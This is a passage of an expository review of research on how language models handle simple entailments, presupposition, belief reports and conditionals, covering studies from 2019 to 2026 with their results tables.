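With two samples of 100, the 15-point difference for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 would have a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points. The model may therefore have barely separated the contexts or separated them moderately well. For gpt-4-0314, the interval would be about 24 to 46 points. Samples of this size are large enough to show that gpt-4-0314 separated the contexts better than gpt-4-0613 did, but far worse than people did.

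Basmov and colleagues also tested their prompt on SNLI, the collection of picture captions that Bowman and colleagues published in 2015, and accuracy was only 71%. LLaMA 2, with its own prompt, reached 61%. Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so the models had understood at least part of the task. But an error rate of 29% on ordinary items suggests that some errors on the trivial items may also come from the prompt or from how the models understood the three labels.

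Some of the 29% probably comes from SNLI itself. People disagree more about ordinary items, and a model that has not been told that both captions describe the same picture can reasonably answer "neutral" instead of "false". Even so, the comparison makes it hard to treat every wrong answer in the 2023 study as a failure to understand a sentence.

The difference between contexts is less open to this doubt than the plain scores are. A confusing prompt could easily make a model answer "true" or "neutral" too often. It would need a more specific effect to erase the difference between "We are happy that" and "I hope", since the question and the three labels are the same in both cases. However, a model that defaulted to one answer whenever the question confused it would produce this pattern, and the answers alone do not rule that out.

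### What have newer models done?

No one appears to have published results for language models from 2025 or 2026 on the pronoun items or on MED. The latest scores for the pronoun pairs are therefore from 2023, and they don't show how current models would do. Choi used all 5,382 MED items in 2026, but to check a rule-based program that marks positions in a sentence as upward or downward. The program agreed with MED at the edited position on 88% of the items.

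The closest later result concerns monotonicity. Liu and colleagues used twelve data sets, including HELP, which has 35,891 pairs and is a sister set to MED. Their April 2025 revision includes reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The table gives the models' accuracy on HELP, in per cent, when they were given no solved examples.

| Model | HELP |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, trained on each data set | 39.47 |
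| GPT-4 | 46.01 |
| QwQ-32B | 61.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.05 |
| o1 mini | 63.69 |

The reasoning models scored 16 to 18 points higher than GPT-4 but still got more than a third of the items wrong. QwQ-32B scored 94% on ReClor, a set of reading questions from the American law school admission test on which people average 63%. It did far better on these questions, which many educated people get wrong, than on items that replace one word with a more general or more specific one.

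The labels may explain part of the gap. HELP, like MED, relies on the monotonicity rule, and people rejected many of the labels this rule gave to new MED pairs. If HELP contains many awkward or disputable sentences, even a perfect reader would score well below 100%. The reasoning models' gain over GPT-4 is easier to interpret than the remaining errors, because all the models answered the same items.

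More reasoning did not help on every data set. On FraCaS, the European test suite of the 1990s, GPT-4 scored 75% and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 60%. Liu and colleagues conclude from such uneven results that the models may rely on superficial features of a data set. They argue that people who have mastered a pattern of reasoning can apply it when the sentences look different.

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (November 2026), Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues tested models on sentences closer in simplicity to the trivial pairs. These were short statements about who did what, with and without "did not". If the premise is "John did not visit PlaceA", the hypothesis "John visited PlaceA" must be false. The hypothesis "John visited PlaceB" cannot be determined, because the premise concerns another place. The prompt assigned a letter to each of three answers, "must be true", "must be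 false" and "cannot be determined". The researchers recorded which letter the model rated most likely as its next word, so the model could not reason in writing first.

The first test used 1,000 events in four versions each, with a negation in neither sentence, only the first, only the second, or both. Two versions are true and two are false, so a model that always gives the same answer gets at most half right. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, was nearly perfect on all four. Phi-4 Mini Instruct, which is even smaller, was less accurate when a sentence contained a negation.

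The items without a definite answer were harder. Doan and colleagues tested seven small open models, and four of them scored below 60% when the two sentences described different events, because they labeled the hypothesis true or false when the premise did not determine which it was. The 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake under non-factives. The other three open models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini Instruct and Gemma 3 12B, scored above 85% on every part of the test.

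Doan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini three premises, only one of which concerned the same event as the hypothesis, and then added or removed "did not" in one premise at a time. A model that understands the sentences should change its preference between "true" and "false" when the relevant premise changes, but not when the others do. Changing the relevant premise shifted Qwen3-8B's preference 37 times as much as changing an irrelevant one, and Phi-4 Mini's 15 times as much. Qwen3-8B was 99% accurate, and Phi-4 Mini was 89% accurate.

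These results show that even a small model, with eight billion parameters, can now use "true", "false" and "cannot be determined" consistently on very simple sentences, so it is less plausible that a recent model would fail the pronoun items merely because it could not handle three labels. But they do not test the pronoun inference itself. Doan and colleagues count two events as the same only if the subject, verb and object are identical. A model could do well by looking for such exact matches and still fail to infer "Someone visited PlaceA" from "John visited PlaceA", where the inference holds even though the subject changes.

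By the end of 2025, some newer models also did well on short arguments in logic, but others did not. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, such as "All dogs are animals; all animals need water; therefore all dogs need water". Each model judged every syllogism under four prompting strategies and three settings for randomness, which largely avoids the problem of relying on single runs. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. The average was 81.7%, and the weakest model scored almost 48 points below the best.

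Presupposition was still difficult in at least one recent test. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered 85% of all items correctly, but only 42% of the items that depended on a presupposition.

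## Why would a fluent model miss an obvious inference?

A model could write fluent English and still judge sentence pairs by a rule of thumb that usually works but ignores part of what the sentences mean. Researchers have proposed several such rules. A full explanation of the 2023 results has to cover two opposite errors. Most models often failed to answer "true" for plain pronoun pairs, where it was the correct answer, and too often wrongly answered "true" after "I hope" or "I guess".

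### Word overlap

A program can do surprisingly well by checking whether the premise contains the hypothesis's words. "The judge was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" and entails it. But "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words and does not entail that the actor paid the judge.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that programs trained on MNLI had picked up this rule because it works well on that dataset. They counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. They then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set of 30,000 pairs made from templates, which covers three versions of the rule. The rule gives the wrong answer on half of the pairs.

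| Version of the rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A premise entails any complete clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

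McCoy and colleagues trained four programs on MNLI, and all four answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS. The strongest, BERT, scored 84% on the MNLI test but 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Online workers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the overlap rule probably did not cause their errors.

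The training data was probably a large part of the cause. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to it, most of the programs did very well on HANS. But the programs did not always apply what they had learned to new kinds of sentence. In one test, the added pairs included passive premises only where the hypothesis did not follow. BERT then got every passive pair wrong where the hypothesis did follow.

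Word overlap could explain some of the errors that Basmov and colleagues found. HANS includes pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", which are much like the adverb items in the 2023 set. BERT scored 8% on these pairs and the other programs scored 0%. Relying on overlap would also produce "true" after "I hope", since the premise still contains nearly every word of the hypothesis. But overlap is a poor explanation for the errors on plain pronoun pairs. "Her brother was singing" and "Someone was singing" share most of their words, so a model that relied on overlap should lean towards "true", which is correct.

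Basmov and colleagues reject the word-overlap explanation for another reason. Adding "We are happy that" to a premise reduces the proportion of its words that also appear in the hypothesis, yet several models then answered "true" more often. On the pronoun items, text-davinci-003 answered "true" 39% of the time for plain premises, 65% under presupposition triggers and 51% under non-factives. They also tested ChatGPT on part of HANS and found no significant bias towards entailment.

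Their argument depends on how we measure overlap. Under McCoy and colleagues' definition, overlap depends on whether the hypothesis contains any word that the premise lacks, and adding words to the premise has little effect on this. The rule then predicts about the same number of "true" answers, not fewer, but it still fails to predict the increase.

A comparison between groups of items gives some support to the idea that models treat a new word in the hypothesis as a sign that the hypothesis does not follow. The adverb hypotheses contain no new words, while the pronoun hypotheses contain "someone" or "something". Text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and LLaMA 2 answered "true" to between 78% and 90% of the adverb items, where that answer was wrong, but to only 31% to 53% of the plain pronoun items, where it was right. The later GPT-4 version showed the opposite pattern, answering "true"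 to 61% of the adverb items and 100% of the pronoun items, so this does not explain every model's answers.

### Memory

A model may also answer "true" because it recognises the hypothesis as a fact. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but a model that had often read that Google owns YouTube could answer correctly without using the premise. If the two sentences were swapped, that model would wrongly answer "true" again, because "Google bought YouTube" is just as familiar. Owning YouTube doesn't entail having bought it, since Google could have created it.

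McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested for this habit in LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 version was text-davinci-003, which the 2023 study of trivial inferences also tested. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving it a premise. They then paired the hypotheses with randomly chosen premises about the same people or things. For example, the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

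Since the premises were random, "entailment" was the wrong answer for about 90% of the new pairs, according to a manual check. The models gave this answer about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true on its own (1.9 times as often for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM).

In another experiment, McKenna and colleagues changed the names in each sentence and kept the rest the same. In one original pair, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". The inference is equally good if Helsinki exports tons of apples, but a model is unlikely to have read that it does. The table gives the percentage of real entailments that each model recognised.

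| Names in both sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders, such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Random rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Random common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

GPT-3.5 missed nearly half of the entailments when the sentences used common names, compared with 8% in the original sentences. The oddness of some new sentences is unlikely to explain this on its own, because random rare names also make odd sentences but did less harm in all three models. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names as an index to retrieve training text. The more training text there is about a name, the more it interferes with a new inference about that name.

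They also compared pairs on which memory gives the right answer with pairs on which it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on the first group and 11 on the second, LLaMA 66 and 8, and PaLM 79 and 32. The effect was less consistent on pairs from the first textual entailment challenge, where PaLM fell only from 87 to 83. LLaMA and PaLM had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so the habit of relying on memory can arise at that first stage of training.

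No one has run these experiments on the pronoun pairs, but they suggest that a model relying on memory would be less likely to answer "true" to a "someone" sentence. A premise about Crown Princess Mary of Denmark contains a name that could bring back a remembered fact, whereas "Someone has given birth to a healthy baby boy" contains no name, much like a sentence about "person X". When McKenna and colleagues used such placeholders, GPT-3.5 recognised only two of the hypotheses as facts. The prediction fits the errors on plain pairs, 56% of which text-davinci-003 labelled "neutral".

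The effect is probably too small to explain those errors alone. Placeholders lowered GPT-3.5's success rate by 17 points, to 76%, but it got only 39% of the plain pronoun pairs right. The comparison is rough, because McKenna and colleagues gave the models four solved examples. Without them, the models did little better than chance, which suggests that misread instructions are part of the problem, as a later section discusses. Memory also cannot explain why adding "We are happy that" changed so many answers, since the hypothesis stayed the same.

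### Word frequency

General words tend to be more common than specific ones. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) reports that in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, general verbs such as "talk" are on average about three times as common as specific ones such as "whisper". Whispering to someone entails talking to them, but not the other way round. A model could therefore often get the right answer by choosing "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has a more common verb than the premise.

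McKenna and colleagues looked for this habit too. They again used random premises, which made "entailment" almost always the wrong answer, and replaced the names with placeholders so that memory was of little use. They used books published between 1950 and 2019 to estimate how common each verb phrase was, and left out pairs whose phrases were about equally common. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common phrase as when the premise did.

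Cheng and colleagues asked what models learn from fine-tuning (further training) on NLI pairs. In all four data sets they examined, hypotheses that followed from their premises had more common verbs than the premises did, on average, and hypotheses that did not follow had rarer ones. The difference was slight in MNLI, but in a data set called Entailment Graphs, the verbs in entailed hypotheses were almost six times as common as those in their premises.

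They fine-tuned four models on Entailment Graphs and tested them on other pairs, divided by whether the frequency rule gives the right answer. In the table, a higher score means the model was better at separating entailments from non-entailments.

| Model | Rule right: before | Rule right: after | Rule wrong: before | Rule wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
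| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The three smaller models gained 7 to 18 points on pairs where the rule is right, but no model gained or lost more than three points on pairs where it is wrong. So nearly all of the smaller models' improvement came on pairs that counting word frequencies could solve. Cheng and colleagues report similar results after fine-tuning on other data sets.

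The rule would help on the plain pronoun pairs. Both research teams measured only verbs, which are the same in "Her brother was singing" and "Someone was singing". But a model that also applied the rule to nouns would usually answer "true", because "someone" is far more common than a phrase such as "Crown Princess Mary of Denmark". The exceptions are pairs in which "someone" replaces a very common word such as "she". A strong tendency to follow the rule therefore cannot explain why most of the models in the 2023 study did not answer "true" on plain pairs.

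After "I hope" or "I guess", the same habit would produce wrong answers, because "someone" is just as common there but the correct answer is "neutral". The later GPT-4 version answered "true" to nearly every pronoun item in both contexts. That fits this pattern, but a general preference for "true" would produce the same scores. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the premise but uses rarer words than the premise does.

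### Conflict with stored knowledge

A model's parametric knowledge, which is what it stored during training, can also mislead it when the text contradicts that knowledge. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) uses passages about things that do not exist to separate this problem from a failure to understand the text.

They began with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. They paired each question with three versions of a one-sentence passage. In the supported version, Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, which matched ChatGPT's answer from memory. In the contradicting version, she fought for immigrants' rights. In the imaginary version, both the passage and the question were about the Zogloxians, an invented people, so ChatGPT could not answer from memory.

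They then wrote each passage in six forms. The model had to copy the answer from the passage, or reply "None" if the passage did not give one.

| Form | Imaginary passage | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | women's rights |
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | None |
| Strong doubt | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | None |
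| Modal verb | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | None |
| "If" clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, ... | None |
| "Would" clause | If ..., the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | None |

The study tested two versions of GPT-3.5, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B and Mistral's Mixtral. On affirmative passages, all of them scored at or near 100% when the passage was supported or imaginary. When the passage contradicted their knowledge, both versions of GPT-3.5 fell below 70%, as did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 with the other prompt were almost unaffected. About 93% of the errors on these passages were replies of "None", and the other 7% were answers from memory. For example, after a passage saying that Germany's currency is now the Deutsche Mark, a model replied that it is the euro.

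The other forms were harder even when the passage was imaginary. Most models did well with "did not", though Mixtral was weaker. "It is unlikely that" caused large drops for LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. All the models did much worse on conditionals and especially on modal verbs. In 94.64% of ChatGPT's errors on the five non-affirmative forms, it ignored the added words and answered as if the passage were affirmative. These errors cannot come from remembered facts, because the Zogloxians are imaginary.

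Stored knowledge made this problem worse. On modal and conditional passages, the models did worst when their stored knowledge supported the passage. One model read that Ryan Reynolds would have been married to Scarlett Johansson in 2012 if his romantic choices had been different, and replied that he was married to her. Most models did best when the passage contradicted their stored knowledge, because the conflict made them more likely to reply "None", which happened to be correct. LLaMA 2 was an exception because it answered from memory more often.

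Basmov and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore information from outside the passage, and asking them in a second step whether the passage supported their answer. Both changes generally raised scores, but modal verbs and conditionals were still much harder than plain or negated statements.

The study helps to explain the wrong "true" answers after "I hope" and "I guess". If a model skips over "might" or "if", it may also skip over "I hope", even without any misleading memory. The plain pronoun errors probably have a different cause. Four of the models were tested in both studies. LLaMA 2, for example, could nearly always say what the Zogloxians fought for after reading a plain sentence about them, but it answered "true" to only 31% of the plain pronoun pairs. Saying what they fought for in effect requires grasping that they fought for something, so the model more likely understood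 the plain sentence but had trouble with the three-way judgement about it. The comparison is indirect, since copying out an answer is easier than classifying a pair.

### Can a model learn entailment from text?

Models may also miss obvious inferences because text contains few examples of them. Someone who has written "Her brother was singing" has no reason to add "Someone was singing". In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more generally that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects sentences to the world outside the text. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen replied that the rarity of such obvious additions is evidence about which sentences follow from others.

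Their proof concerns an idealised speaker who wants to give the listener new information with little effort. They call such speakers Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. Suppose a speaker has said sentence *x*. The probability that the speaker says *y* next is proportional to

exp(α*I*(*y* | *x*) − *c*(*y*))

Here *I*(*y* | *x*) is the information that *y* adds for a listener who has heard *x*, *c*(*y*) is the penalty for saying *y*, which may simply be its length, and α is the weight the speaker gives to being informative. The main assumption is that the listener immediately grasps everything that *x* implies, so a sentence that follows from *x* adds no information.

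Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, and let *p*(*x*$) be the probability that it consists of *x* alone. The theorem is that *x* entails *y* if and only if

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)

If *x* entails *y*, then neither saying *y* after *x* nor stopping adds information. The choice between them depends only on their costs, so the left side of the equation equals exp(*c*($) − *c*(*y*)), where *c*($) is the cost of stopping. Repeating *y* after *y* also adds no information, so the right side has the same value.

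For example, suppose that texts consisting only of "Someone was singing" are a thousand times as common as texts that begin with that sentence twice. Then texts consisting only of "Her brother was singing" should be a thousand times as common as texts that begin with it and continue with "Someone was singing". In the other direction, the theorem needs a correction, which its authors later published, because the two sides can also be equal when *y* almost contradicts *x*.

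Even if people spoke this way, the evidence would be hard to collect. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the number in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of *p*(*yy*) accurate, since people rarely say the same sentence twice in a row.

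Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used each model's own probabilities to calculate

log *p*(*xy*) − log *p*(*x*$) − log *p*(*yy*) + log *p*(*y*$)

By the theorem, this score should be near zero for entailments and higher for other pairs. On four large NLI data sets, it distinguished entailments from other pairs better than chance, and it generally worked better in models that predicted text better. But the scores were higher for entailments, even after the researchers removed contradictions, which are unlikely continuations for a different reason. Pairs that depended on "all" and "some" also showed this reversal, while pairs that depended on "and" and "or" followed the original theorem.

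The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. The researchers searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that followed from the five before them, and found that these made up 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source. By their estimate, the figure for Gricean speakers would be at most about 0.001%. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated something, often for emphasis, and another 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer described in detail what was wrong with the oysters and then added that they were disappointing.

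Merrill and colleagues showed that speakers' habit of repeating things in case the listener missed them would not explain the reversal. Speakers may instead give reasons before a conclusion, which could explain it because the reasons make the conclusion easier to follow and so more worth stating. But this account does not predict which constructions show the reversal. The models may also have misjudged some of the probabilities.

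Writers have even less reason to write "Someone was singing" after "Her brother was singing" than to state most other entailed sentences, because it adds neither a useful conclusion nor emphasis. Models may therefore see few direct examples of the inferences people find most obvious. This is still a guess, because no one has applied the 2024 test to the pronoun pairs.

GPT-2 learned only by predicting text, yet its probabilities reflect entailment to some degree, which suggests that models can learn something about entailment from text alone. But the theorem does not describe how people write, and beating chance is far short of the near-perfect accuracy people achieve on trivial items.

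The results also weaken the opposite conclusion that Basmov and colleagues drew in 2023, that language models do not learn entailment "naturally". Their evidence comes from answers to questions, and a model may have learned something it does not use when answering. Llama 2 70B may be an example. Its probabilities separated entailments from other pairs in the 2024 study, though imperfectly, while its chat version failed on more than two thirds of the plain pronoun pairs. The two studies used different sentences, and the chat version had been trained further, so a fair test would take both measurements from the same model on the same pairs.

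## How do models handle belief, presupposition and conditionals?

In the 2023 study, most models treated a clause as a fact even when it followed "I hope" or "I guess". Researchers have since tested belief, presupposition, "if" and related expressions separately, often with newer models and larger groups of people.

### Belief and knowledge

Saying that someone knows X presupposes that X is true, but saying that they believe X does not. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models distinguish what a person believes from what is true. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?", and the model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The correct answer is yes even if X is false, because the question is only about the user's belief. The third-person version uses someone else's belief, as in "Mary believes that X".

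The 15 models in the 2024 version of the study acknowledged false beliefs 54.4% of the time when they were stated in the first person and about 81% when they were stated in the third. The version published in November 2025 covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the publisher's press release, reports that the models were less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. "Newer models" here means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

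| Belief | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe that..." | 38.6% less likely | 34.3% less likely |
| "Mary believes that..." | 15.5% less likely | 1.6% less likely |

The newer models had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs, so they evidently understand what "believes" reports. They did have trouble confirming a user's own false belief, and according to Nature Asia, they tended to correct the user instead. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes humans use. ChatGPT replies that the 10% figure is a myth. Zou adds that models designed for reasoning still had such problems.

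This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 error. The models are asked what somebody believes, and they rely too much on whether X is true. The newer error may have more to do with how companies train chatbots than with how well they understand language, since correcting a user's misconception is usually helpful.

The choice of expression also matters. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) repeated the first-person task on ten open models with 18 expressions, including "think", "am certain", "was told" and "seriously doubt". Accuracy was up to 50 points higher on true claims than on false ones with some expressions, and up to 14 points lower with others. The gap shrank or reversed with negative expressions such as "don't believe". We would expect this if the models tend to correct mistakes, because someone who doesn't believe a false claim has made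 no mistake.

Models can also follow beliefs about beliefs in the third person. In a test from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), one character has a false belief about a colour and a second character knows the truth. The model has to say what the second character thinks the first one believes. Both colours appear in the text in random order, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the latest one. Models trained only to predict text wrongly gave the true colour at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters. Models further trained to follow instructions began to succeed between three and seven billion parameters, and the frontier models made no errors.

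*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that both people and models lean towards taking a belief to be false when they read that someone "thinks" it. This differs from the textbook account, in which "thinks" is non-factive and leaves open whether the belief is true. One reason may be that a speaker who agreed with the belief could have said "knows".

### Does Theo have a wife?

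Most people who hear "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" conclude that Theo has a wife. The phrase "his wife" is a presupposition trigger, and what it presupposes seems to hold whatever Theo thinks of sonnets. But influential theories of meaning predict only a weaker presupposition, that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem. With the sentence as premise and "Theo has a wife" as hypothesis, these theories predict the label "neutral", but people choose "entailment".

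*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on sentences like this. Two were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, older models already trained for NLI on MNLI, and the other two were Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. On the 900 original pairs, RoBERTa and DeBERTa always gave the human label rather than the theoretical one. Llama gave the human label 74% to 86% of the time, depending on the sentence type, and Gemma did poorly.

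A model could get these perfect scores by always answering "entailment", because that is the human label for all 900 pairs. Azin and colleagues therefore changed the trigger in some premises so that the hypothesis, such as "Matt has a wetsuit", no longer followed.

| Premise | Gold label |
|---|---|
| If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | entailment |
| If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his garment. | neutral |
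| If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit. | neutral |

The models recognised only 24% to 52% of the changed pairs as neutral. Further training on conditionals with presuppositions did not solve the problem. RoBERTa and DeBERTa then scored 99% to 100% on the original pairs and on versions with a different sentence structure, but all four models scored below 4% when the trigger was "again" and its content had changed. From "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again", they would typically conclude that Nadia had watched Star Wars.

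The training also lowered some scores. In another set of pairs, the researchers changed only words that had no bearing on the presupposition. Before training, every model except Gemma scored above 80% on the "again" pairs in this set. Afterwards, Llama scored 47% and the others scored below 15%. The training data included pairs with "again" and a related "if" clause that were labelled neutral, and the models had probably learned to associate this combination with the neutral label.

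This comparison rests on little human evidence. The labels for the original pairs came from an earlier dataset, and only one linguist checked the changed pairs. Readers might also be unsure how to interpret "he'll bring his garment". But few readers would infer anything about Star Wars from a sentence about Titanic, so doubtful labels can't explain scores below 4%.

### How likely is the presupposition?

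The same sentences also allow a finer comparison, because people can find a presupposition more or less likely. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 120 English speakers rate 90 sentences. For "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", they rated how likely it was that Jack has a wetsuit, from 0 to 7. In other sentences, the "if" clause had little or nothing to do with the presupposition, as in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". Some participants also read a line of background, such as where the person came from.

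People gave higher ratings when the "if" clause was relevant. The table shows how four models did when given the background line. The correlation measures how closely a model's ranking of the sentences matched people's, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The last column is the percentage of criteria on a checklist, based on linguistic theory, that the model's explanations met.

| Model | Mean rating, relevant clause | Mean rating, irrelevant clause | Correlation with people | Explanation score |
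|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.43 | 6.17 | not significant | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.43 | 6.87 | 0.26 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.07 | 4.30 | 0.30 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.00 | 5.73 | 0.38 | 39 |

So the model whose ratings were closest to people's had the worst explanations, although even its ratings correlated only weakly with theirs. Azin and colleagues suggest that the small models may match people through associations between words, such as "scuba diver" and "wetsuit". The larger models may also just be better at putting an explanation into words. Another model, Claude Haiku 4, applied the checklist and agreed with two linguistics students on 79% of the judgements they checked.

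GPT-5 and Gemini gave higher ratings when the "if" clause was irrelevant, whereas people gave lower ones. The models' pattern has some support in theory. On the account that Azin and colleagues begin with, a listener who sees that diving makes a wetsuit likely may conclude only that Jack has one if he dives. Liking coffee does not make a wetsuit more likely, so the listener should conclude that Sara has one whether or not she likes coffee. People may have rated Sara's wetsuit as less likely because the sentence is strange, or because they relied on how many coffee drinkers own wetsuits. GPT-5 rated both wetsuits 6 out of 7 and cited the possessive. It is defensible to read "her wetsuit" as implying that she has one.

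### "If" and "only if"

In elementary logic, "if *p*, then *q*" (*p* → *q*) is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. So if Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", her sentence leaves open whether Paul could get the money without mowing the lawn, perhaps by cooking dinner. Most listeners nevertheless take her to mean that he gets the money only if he mows it. They strengthen *p* → *q* to *p* ↔ *q*, which is true when *p* and *q* are both true or both false.

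Other "if" sentences work differently. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" suggests that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Linguists call these biscuit conditionals, after a philosopher's example about biscuits on a sideboard.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and 313 people on both kinds of sentence in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Each item included a short context (for example, the lawn has not been mowed) and a question about what follows "based on what Mary says". In the crucial items, the "if" clause was false.

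| Question | Answer from logic alone | Expected human answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul did not mow the lawn. Did he get €50? | cannot tell | no | over 88% |
| John is not hungry. Is there pizza in the oven? | cannot tell | yes | 57% |

Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the logical meaning of "if". Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2, treated every "if" as "if and only if". This gave the expected answer about the lawn but the wrong one about the pizza, so Llama 3.3 scored 97% on sentences like the lawn example and 17% on sentences like the pizza example. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the logical meaning, scored 11% and 3%.

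Morosi and colleagues conclude that models are accurate about literal meaning but mostly miss what people infer from context. When the "if" clause was true, the models did about as well as people. Open-weight models did no better or worse overall than closed ones, and reasoning models did no better or worse than others.

The strongest models may have understood "if" despite their low scores, because Morosi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected human one. A model got no credit for saying that Mary's words didn't settle the matter, though a trivial inference test would count that answer, "neutral", as correct. The stronger criticism is that many models applied one reading to every sentence, while people distinguished the lawn example from the pizza example, though not very consistently.

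Reasoning before answering may push models towards literal readings. People often take "some guests left" to mean that not all of them did, and "tea or coffee" to mean not both, although the literal meanings allow "all" and "both". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) compared models with and without such reasoning. Reasoning made readings of "some" or "or" more literal in 30 of 40 open reasoning models and less literal in four. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 gave the everyday reading of "some" 20.6 percentage points less often than at minimal effort, and the everyday reading of "or" 18.8 points less often. This effect can explain only part of how models handle "if", because Morosi and colleagues found no overall difference between reasoning models and others.

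### Who told you?

Basmov and colleagues used "reportedly" to make an entailment neutral. Turkish speakers often express something similar with a verb ending. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" typically means that Ahmet saw Ali and that the speaker witnessed this. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali. Linguists write the two endings as -DI and -mIş, and call this kind of marking evidentiality.

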